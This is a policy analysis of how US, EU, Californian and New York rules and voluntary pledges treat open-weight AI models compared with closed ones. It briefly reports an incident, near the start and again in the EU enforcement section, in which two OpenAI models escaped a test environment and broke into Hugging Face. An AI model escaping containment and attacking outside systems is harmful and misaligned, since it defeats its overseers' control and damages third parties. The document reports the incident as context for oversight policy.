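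Testing a nearly finished model gives a better picture of what the public will get, but it does not prevent harm that a model causes during development. OpenAI had disclosed one such case the week before, in which two of its most advanced models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the models between 9 and 13 July (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). This may help to explain why officials concentrated on closed developers, whose models had caused the most visible incident of the summer.

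### How the exemption works

The framework reportedly excludes open models from its definition of a covered model, and separately provides that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their developers release them. Officials could later extend the review to open models without violating the second provision, because the review takes place before release.

The definition depends on whether a model is closed-source, so an official reviewing an unreleased model can only rely on whether the developer plans to publish the weights. A careful framework would require developers to submit a model as soon as they drop a plan to publish its weights. Nobody outside the process knows whether this framework does.

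The reported exemption covers only American open models. Chinese ones fall outside the review because their developers have no incentive to join. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, who said the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Another source in the article explains that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be on good terms with the government. The administration had considered other measures for Chinese models, including trade restrictions, conditions on American companies that host the models, and an official warning against using them.

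Some experts told Axios that the exemption would help China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same ones, and inferred that the administration feared a "closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

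The argument about a boost is only partly convincing. Chinese developers would have skipped the review whatever it covered. If they gain an advantage, it is because American closed models may wait a month for testing while Chinese models don't. Exempting American open models does not add to that advantage, and it keeps American open-weight developers on equal terms with their Chinese rivals. Chan's observation matters more for safety. The open models closest to the frontier are mostly Chinese, so a voluntary American scheme would miss most of them even without an exemption.

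For the same reason, the exemption probably changed little in August 2026. To qualify, a model must reportedly match the state of the art, and sources doubted that even Meta's and SpaceX's models would do so. Few American open-weight models could have been much closer to that threshold. The exemption will start to matter when an American company is ready to publish the weights of a model that would otherwise qualify.

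### Whether open models will come in later

The administration appears to have anticipated that case. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua based on American coverage, adds that open-weight models exempt at first might need review if they later made a breakthrough in capability. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that how the administration would bring frontier models into the framework was still "to be discussed and to be determined".

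If capability becomes the trigger, the exemption will be temporary, protecting open-weight developers only until one of them catches up with the best closed models. This would address the main complaint about the exemption, that two equally dangerous models get different treatment, but only for the most capable models.

Such a trigger would also be hard to operate. To learn that an open-weight model has reached the frontier, officials have to test it or see reliable scores before release, but an exempt developer has no reason to submit the model. If officials find out only after publication, it is too late for a pre-release review. They could ask every developer to report a few benchmark results before publishing weights and reserve the full review for models with high scores, but that would already be a light form of coverage.

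CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had yet to release the document. As of early December 2026, no later announcement of its publication, or of a decision on open models, has come to light, so the exemption reported in August is the most recent public information. Officials may have changed the terms privately.

### How voluntary the review is

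The government intervened in the release of two companies' models in June, before the framework existed. In the first case, the Commerce Department, which administers US export controls, banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The ban essentially forced Anthropic to withdraw them from the market, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). This was probably because a company that can't check every user's nationality can comply only by shutting everyone out. The withdrawal was temporary, and by August organisations could register to use Mythos 5.

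Later the same month, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. Altman then told employees in a memo that a restricted launch was "not our preferred long term model" for future releases, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The administration lifted the limits about two weeks later, and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

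Commerce's directive to Anthropic was legally an order, while OpenAI agreed to a request. But OpenAI agreed just after seeing a competitor lose its best products, and a company in that position may not feel free to refuse. Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* (2026), took some comfort from the episode because it suggested that the government was not simply trying to cripple Anthropic and had stopped ignoring the risks altogether. But he objected strongly to the White House deciding case by case, without published rules, who could use a model.

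Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A White House official had already rejected the idea that companies need approval in July, when reporters described the end of the GPT-5.6 limits as a green light. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, citing the clause on licensing in the June order and adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release.

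The official was right that no licence exists, in the sense of a permission developers must have to release a model legally. But the clause protects developers less than the official implied. It limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Commerce did not need Section 3 to act against Fable and Mythos. A developer that declines a review can still face an order under another law, and the executive order gives it no right to sue.

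Developers have acted as though they understood this. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI delayed its latest class of tools while the administration finished the framework, and the executives who told him that skipping the review would be risky described the same pressure. Thierer's description fits the events of June and July fairly well for the three leading closed developers. How well it fits the finished framework is harder to judge, because no public account describes a company refusing a review or the government objecting to a release after one.

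All of this pressure worked because both companies had kept their weights and could still restrict access. How far export law applies to weights that are already public is a separate legal question. In practice, an open-weight developer has less to fear from officials after it releases a model, and officials worried about the model have more reason to act before release. A scheme that leaves open models out of its only pre-release check gives up the government's one chance to act effectively.

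### Complaints from developers outside the room

The administration chose which companies would hear the terms. According to Nolan, the 4 August meeting included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions, Gold (2026) reported in Semafor's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Open-weight developers did have one powerful representative in Nvidia, which publishes models of its own and whose staff took part in the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before.

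Developers exempt from the review complain about it mainly because they worry about losing customers. If the US government tests the leading closed models, buyers may come to regard those models as "government-approved" and all others as risky. A hospital or bank might well prefer a model that the NSA has examined. Nolan found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could volunteer a model for review, or what would follow if they did. An exempt developer that wants an official result may therefore have no way to get one.

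This harm is plausible but so far hypothetical, as none of the complaints includes evidence of customers switching. It also depends on the government or the developers publicising which models have been reviewed, which would be hard to reconcile with a secret programme. Exempt developers also benefit, because they avoid a delay of up to a month and the cost of secure facilities and access logs. Nolan notes that some people expect the exemption to help companies that are trying to catch up. The exemption could therefore help a small developer release quickly but hurt its sales to cautious customers. Letting exempt developers volunteer for review would remove most of the harm to sales.

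On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing the terms only with the largest companies could "unduly influence market structure" and entrench those companies' models. It also warns of regulatory capture. David Sacks has used the same phrase against proposals for stricter rules, so the charge depends little on whether a scheme is strict or lenient. A rule that only incumbents can read may favour them in either case. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) makes a similar case.

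According to Mitchell, the administration's defenders cite national security and point out that the framework is still changing. An official told Axios that the White House was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. On secrecy, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The coalition also accepts in its letter that the government may need to withhold some portions. Chilson's distinction is sensible because publishing the questions on a hacking test would ruin the test, whereas a developer couldn't use the published rule on open models to make a dangerous model look safe. The order itself supports this distinction, since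 it classifies the benchmarking process but leaves the framework unclassified.

Two attempts to obtain the text rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a request, arguing that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies on 7 August for the text, the participants' names and the programme's legal authority. It received no substantive response and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that officials are applying the framework in secret "pursuant to unknown legal authorities".

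A successful suit would make the exact wording public and settle several of the points that matter most to open-weight developers: whether the exemption depends on a developer's plans or on what it has already done, whether it covers foreign models, and whether it ends at some level of capability.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The government had a simpler arrangement before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a model-testing body in the Commerce Department, signs agreements with individual developers. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before launch for their effects on national security and public safety, and continue testing them afterwards. When these three joined, CAISI had already completed more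 than 40 evaluations, Hadas Gold reported for CNN.

A voluntary agreement covers the companies that sign it, so it doesn't need to define a frontier model or include a rule about open weights. CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test models that are already downloadable, because it can download the weights as anyone can. The benefit of a developer's cooperation is that CAISI can test a model before the public has a copy.

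The scope is also broader than the order's, because public safety includes much more than hacking. But a company that hasn't signed has promised nothing, and CAISI has no threshold at which it could expect a newcomer to sign.

After the June order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews for the time being. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes it. During such a pause, independent researchers can still test an open-weight model themselves and publish the results, but with a closed model they depend much more on what the developer and its official testers disclose.

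### The international pledges and the Joint Commitment

Companies have also made broader promises, generally about how they run their own safety work. Many of these are modeled on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the start, including Meta and Mistral, which both publish weights, and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels.

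The Seoul text applies to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Read strictly, this relative threshold excludes open-weight models that trail the leaders. The text has no separate rule for open weights and mentions weights only in promises to protect proprietary or unreleased ones from theft. The drafters evidently assumed that signatories would release some weights and left the decision to each company's own risk assessment. The promise to keep risk below an intolerable level could be demanding for a company that takes it seriously. If a model stays below that level only because of safeguards around a hosted service, the company can't publish the weights, because the safeguards would not go with them.

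The newest American pledge came on 29 September 2026, when Trump met the heads of leading AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a document that Trump published as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It is better known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its four points focus on independent audits and strong internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

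"Morally binding" means that signatories can break the commitment without breaking the law. The commitment calls for oversight by company boards and leaves room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path to self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

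The August framework exempts Nvidia's downloadable models regardless of their capabilities, but by signing the Joint Commitment, Nvidia accepted audits and internal controls for frontier models. An auditor can examine how a company tested a model and who approved its release, whether the company sells access to the model or posts its weights. Both documents came from the same administration within two months, so the August exemption doesn't seem to reflect a view that open-weight developers should be free of all scrutiny.

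The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call was too weak.

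The Paris Call also includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. Mistral can keep it for its hosted service, but not for weights that people have already downloaded. Outside testing doesn't have this problem if it takes place before release.

A further pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, appeared in December. It sets out ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI, and its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

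| Scheme | Who takes part | Position of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies that signed, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu | No separate rule; the text mentions weights only as something to protect before release |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in the latest round | Testing before launch can work for either kind |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Developers that choose to engage | No reference to them |
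| August framework, 2026 | Makers of state-of-the-art closed US models | Reportedly excluded, with an extension under consideration |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Six US companies | Signatories include Nvidia, which publishes weights |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Signatories include Mistral, but a shutdown promise can't reach downloaded copies |

The August framework is the only one of these schemes known to exclude open models by definition. The others depend mainly on which companies agree to take part. A pledge covers an open-weight developer that signs it, but a company can avoid the duties by not signing, as the developers of several of the strongest open-weight models have done. No Chinese company signed the Joint Commitment. Z.ai's signature in Seoul shows that Chinese developers will sometimes join an international pledge, but they seem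 very unlikely to submit a model to a review in which the NSA decides what is covered.

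## Binding law: the European Union, California, New York and US export rules

Statutes apply to every company within their scope, including those that decline to sign voluntary pledges. The European Union and California already have laws on frontier models in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three exempts developers from their main safety duties for publishing a model's weights. Publishing does change some smaller duties, chiefly how much paperwork the developer of a weaker model has in the EU and how long a developer must guard its weights against theft.

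### Systemic risk and high-impact capabilities

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that trained it and put it on the EU market. Posting weights on a public repository counts as putting a model on the market, just as opening an API does. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on how it interprets this part of the Act. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission's AI Office bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

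Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test the models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from intruders.

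A model falls into this higher class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this relative threshold would be hard to apply on its own, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The guidelines count later training and generating synthetic training data toward this total, as well as the main run.

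The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk changes as the most advanced models improve, but its compute threshold has stayed at the 10²⁵ FLOP that legislators set, so the two no longer match. Researchers usually estimate that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that used the same compute today to train a model no better than GPT-4 would have to treat it as a systemic risk, while the much newer Kimi K2 and GLM-5 fall below the threshold.

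The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. They wanted the Commission to raise it, consider capability-based thresholds, or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that EU governments had also urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the compute threshold at 10²⁵.

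The threshold matters more to open-weight developers than to closed ones because models above it lose the Act's open-source exemption. If the Commission raised the threshold, some open-weight models would regain the exemption and no longer be subject to the safety duties.

### Designation and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this duty can begin before training does, because companies plan large training runs and allocate the compute in advance. Officials may therefore learn about an open-weight model while the developer still has the only copy.

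The provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the Commission. It must show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk despite its compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A company whose inefficient method produced a mediocre model could plausibly succeed. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

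The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, including the number of parameters and benchmark results. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the market once it has been made available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That test suits hosted services, which keep customer accounts, much better than weights that people can download from several places without registering.

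Without a change in the compute threshold, the systemic-risk duties could apply to a model like Kimi K2 only if the Commission designated it, or if its provider or the Commission concluded from tests that it already met the definition. *Recital 111*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, recognises that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. By then it is too late to postpone an open-weight release.

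### What the open-source exemption covers

Below the systemic-risk line, a provider of an open-source model does not have to prepare technical documentation or information for companies that build on the model. A provider outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. Both must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data. The exemption therefore reduces paperwork but not safety testing, which is not required for any model below the line.

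CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the conditions for the exemption: the licence must be free and open-source, the provider must not monetise the model, and the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must be public. The Act doesn't require the developer to publish its training data or code, so a model can qualify for the exemption and still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition.

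The guidelines also disqualify licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or impose extra terms on users above a certain size. A licence may require users to credit the developer. It may also include proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, although the usual definition of open source would not allow such restrictions.

Charging for access to the model counts as monetisation, as does requiring people to buy support to use it, but selling optional support does not.

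Kimi K3 would probably not qualify under these tests, because large companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. GLM-5.3 would probably fail too, because its licence has a revenue condition. GLM-5.3 Flash is under the MIT licence and should pass the licence test. Europe thus treats two kinds of downloadable model differently for reasons unrelated to danger. The distinction makes more sense as a reward for sharing, and it does little harm while the reward is only relief from documentation requirements.

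### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model may become a provider in their own right. The guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the test applies only to downstream actors, and that exceeding the threshold indicates provider status but doesn't automatically confer it.

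A modifier often can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model. For these cases, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fixed thresholds to use instead: a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. A modifier that passes the threshold for an ordinary model becomes a provider but has to document only its own changes. One that passes the threshold for a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

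Very few people will ever cross these thresholds. A third of the compute used to train a 10²⁵ FLOP systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.

DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model shows how much a model can gain from training far below the line. If each of the 800,000 or so examples had 10,000 tokens, which is a generous guess, one pass through them would take:

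6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Qwen had trained the original on about 18 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third of that is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, hundreds of times what DeepSeek's training run used. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than DeepSeek's run did.

The high threshold spares hobbyists, universities and small firms from duties they could not meet, and the Commission presents it as support for innovation. It also means that a person who strips the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model and reposts it will not normally be a provider under this part of the Act. Only the original developer has systemic-risk duties, although it had no part in the change, so European law depends heavily on what that developer did before release.

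### The Code of Practice and its comparisons with open models

The Act states its systemic-risk duties in a few general sentences. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance, turns them into specific commitments. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code gives companies limited protection, since its own objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that only formal European standards can create a legal presumption that a provider complies. The Commission has not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

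Under the Code, a signatory must fully assess a model's risks before putting it on the market, whether as a download or a hosted service, and send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers them acceptable. The signatory doesn't have to wait for approval, but the report is close to what critics of the American exemption want for open-weight models, which is a safety assessment that reaches the government before release.

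The Code does treat the two kinds of model differently when it comes to theft. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models and infrastructure from intruders. At a minimum, the defences should withstand a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. The commitment has two limits:

- A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download.
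- The duty ends once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The exemption is based on marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. The best open-weight model in the world therefore determines the minimum security that European law expects through the Code, even if that model's developer hasn't signed the Code. Each time Z.ai or Moonshot publishes a stronger model, some closed developers may be able to drop protections.

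The Code gives no clear method for deciding whether a closed model is inferior to an open one if, for example, it is better than GLM-5.3 at biology and worse at everything else. A cautious reading would require the open model to be at least as strong in every dangerous area, because otherwise someone who stole the closed model could still gain a dangerous capability that the open model lacks. The Code's glossary also defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so a signatory might not be able to rely on a downloadable model outside that class.

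Commitment 6 covers only theft and other unauthorised access. The Code contains no similar exemption from assessing or reducing a model's risks, so a developer cannot skip the assessment by pointing to a stronger open-weight model. Signatories must also consider their "release and distribution strategy" when they choose safeguards, and make those safeguards robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning. One of the Code's example safeguards is holding back the weights at first.

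An appendix also allows a signatory to do less outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through the full process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the reference on the relevant benchmarks, and the signatory must not know of any difference that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model can be another company's, but only if the signatory has enough information to assess it, including the weights. If the weights are downloadable, the signatory has part of that information, but it would also need to know a good deal about how the other developer built the model. Using a closed model as the reference for a downloadable one is much harder, because the downloadable model lacks any filters that help make the closed model safe.

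### Who signed, and enforcement since August 2026

In August 2025, the European Commission announced 26 early signatories of its code of practice for general-purpose AI (Kroet, 2025). Meta declined to sign. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Several of these companies publish weights, including OpenAI and Google, which also have closed models. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make the strongest Chinese open-weight models, are not on the list and would have to show compliance by other means.

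The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million only on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

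The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients and dates the requests to 1 September.

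On 11 September, after incidents in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can credibly threaten to recall a hosted model.

By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, which ones affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from safety groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the Commission to go beyond questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including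 their training compute, and want the EU to be able to verify these declarations.

No fine or recall of a general-purpose model is publicly known as of early December 2026. The known follow-up questions have gone to the two companies where the incidents happened, both of which sell closed models. The Commission has not yet had to deal with a foreign open-weight developer that ignored its letters.

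### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

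All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In their transparency reports, they must summarise the risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

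SB 53 neither exempts open weights nor adds duties for them. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly covers offering weights for download. A large developer's framework must explain how it secures unreleased weights, so this duty, like the European one, ends when the weights are published. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the shutdown requirement that open-weight developers strongly opposed in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

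California's law is even less likely than the EU's to cover people who modify open-weight models. A person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute themselves to meet the 10²⁶ threshold. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it on a few rented machines uses far less than that.

SB 53 is stricter than the EU Code about what counts as already available. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. It excludes the risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore discount information found in textbooks, but can't discount dangerous advice just because an open-weight model already gives it.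 This keeps developers from using each release to justify the next.

The revenue test ties the strictest duties to a company's size, and it may favour open-weight developers without mentioning them. When independent providers rent out Kimi K3, their customers' money does not go to Moonshot the way fees for a closed model go to its developer. A start-up could publish a very capable model and stay well below $500 million, but the test offers no such relief to large groups such as Meta or Alibaba.

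SB 53's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations may now exempt more than its revenue test does. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below the threshold and so would not be frontier models under the law, though the company is still bound for any model above it. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can change them.

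### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act was originally stricter. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban could have been especially hard for open-weight developers to comply with, because they can't rely on hosted filters. The bill also covered some models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

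Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended law uses the same tests of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

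The act has no special rule for open-weight models either. A company that already complies with SB 53 will mostly need to report incidents faster, whether its models are open-weight or closed. Both laws require developers to explain their decisions, but neither lets officials stop a release simply because the model is dangerous.

### Earlier federal attempts

The federal government tried to define dangerous models before either state did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered "dual-use foundation models". These had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

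This threshold was based on harm, and its wording accounted for open weights in two ways. It included models that users could easily make dangerous, and it applied even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse.

The definition was hard to apply directly, so the order set a temporary reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights and their safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it.

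President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no reporting duty took its place. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 came almost a year and a half after the revocation.

Order 14110 had also called for advice on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report judged open weights by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

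The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence about models' abilities and risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one, possibly by restricting the release of some weights. This was a sensible response to the uncertainty, but it would only work if somebody set the thresholds and had the staff to check them. The report imposed no duties. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favorable to open-weight models. It encouraged them and left the decision on release to developers.

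The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, mainly to limit where advanced chips could go. It was the only one of these efforts to control weights directly. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. Published weights were exempt, in line with US export law, which generally doesn't control technology that anyone can already obtain.

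The rule went further and left out any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one. As open models improved, the line would have risen without any action by officials. At the time this made no practical difference. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models, had trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That was well below 10²⁶. The provision mattered more as a principle, and the EU Code adopted a similar one six months later. Both protect secrets only while they are worth stealing. This is reasonable for theft and export, where the harm comes from someone obtaining a model they could not otherwise have. But it does not justify leaving open-weight models untested, because a model that sets the baseline may itself be dangerous.

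In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It also issued guidance on chips and promised a replacement rule. No general control on exporting weights appears to have followed. The department has instead acted case by case. In June 2026, for example, it barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

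### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Like the state laws, it distinguishes frontier developers from large frontier developers. It also defines "catastrophic risk" and "frontier model", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

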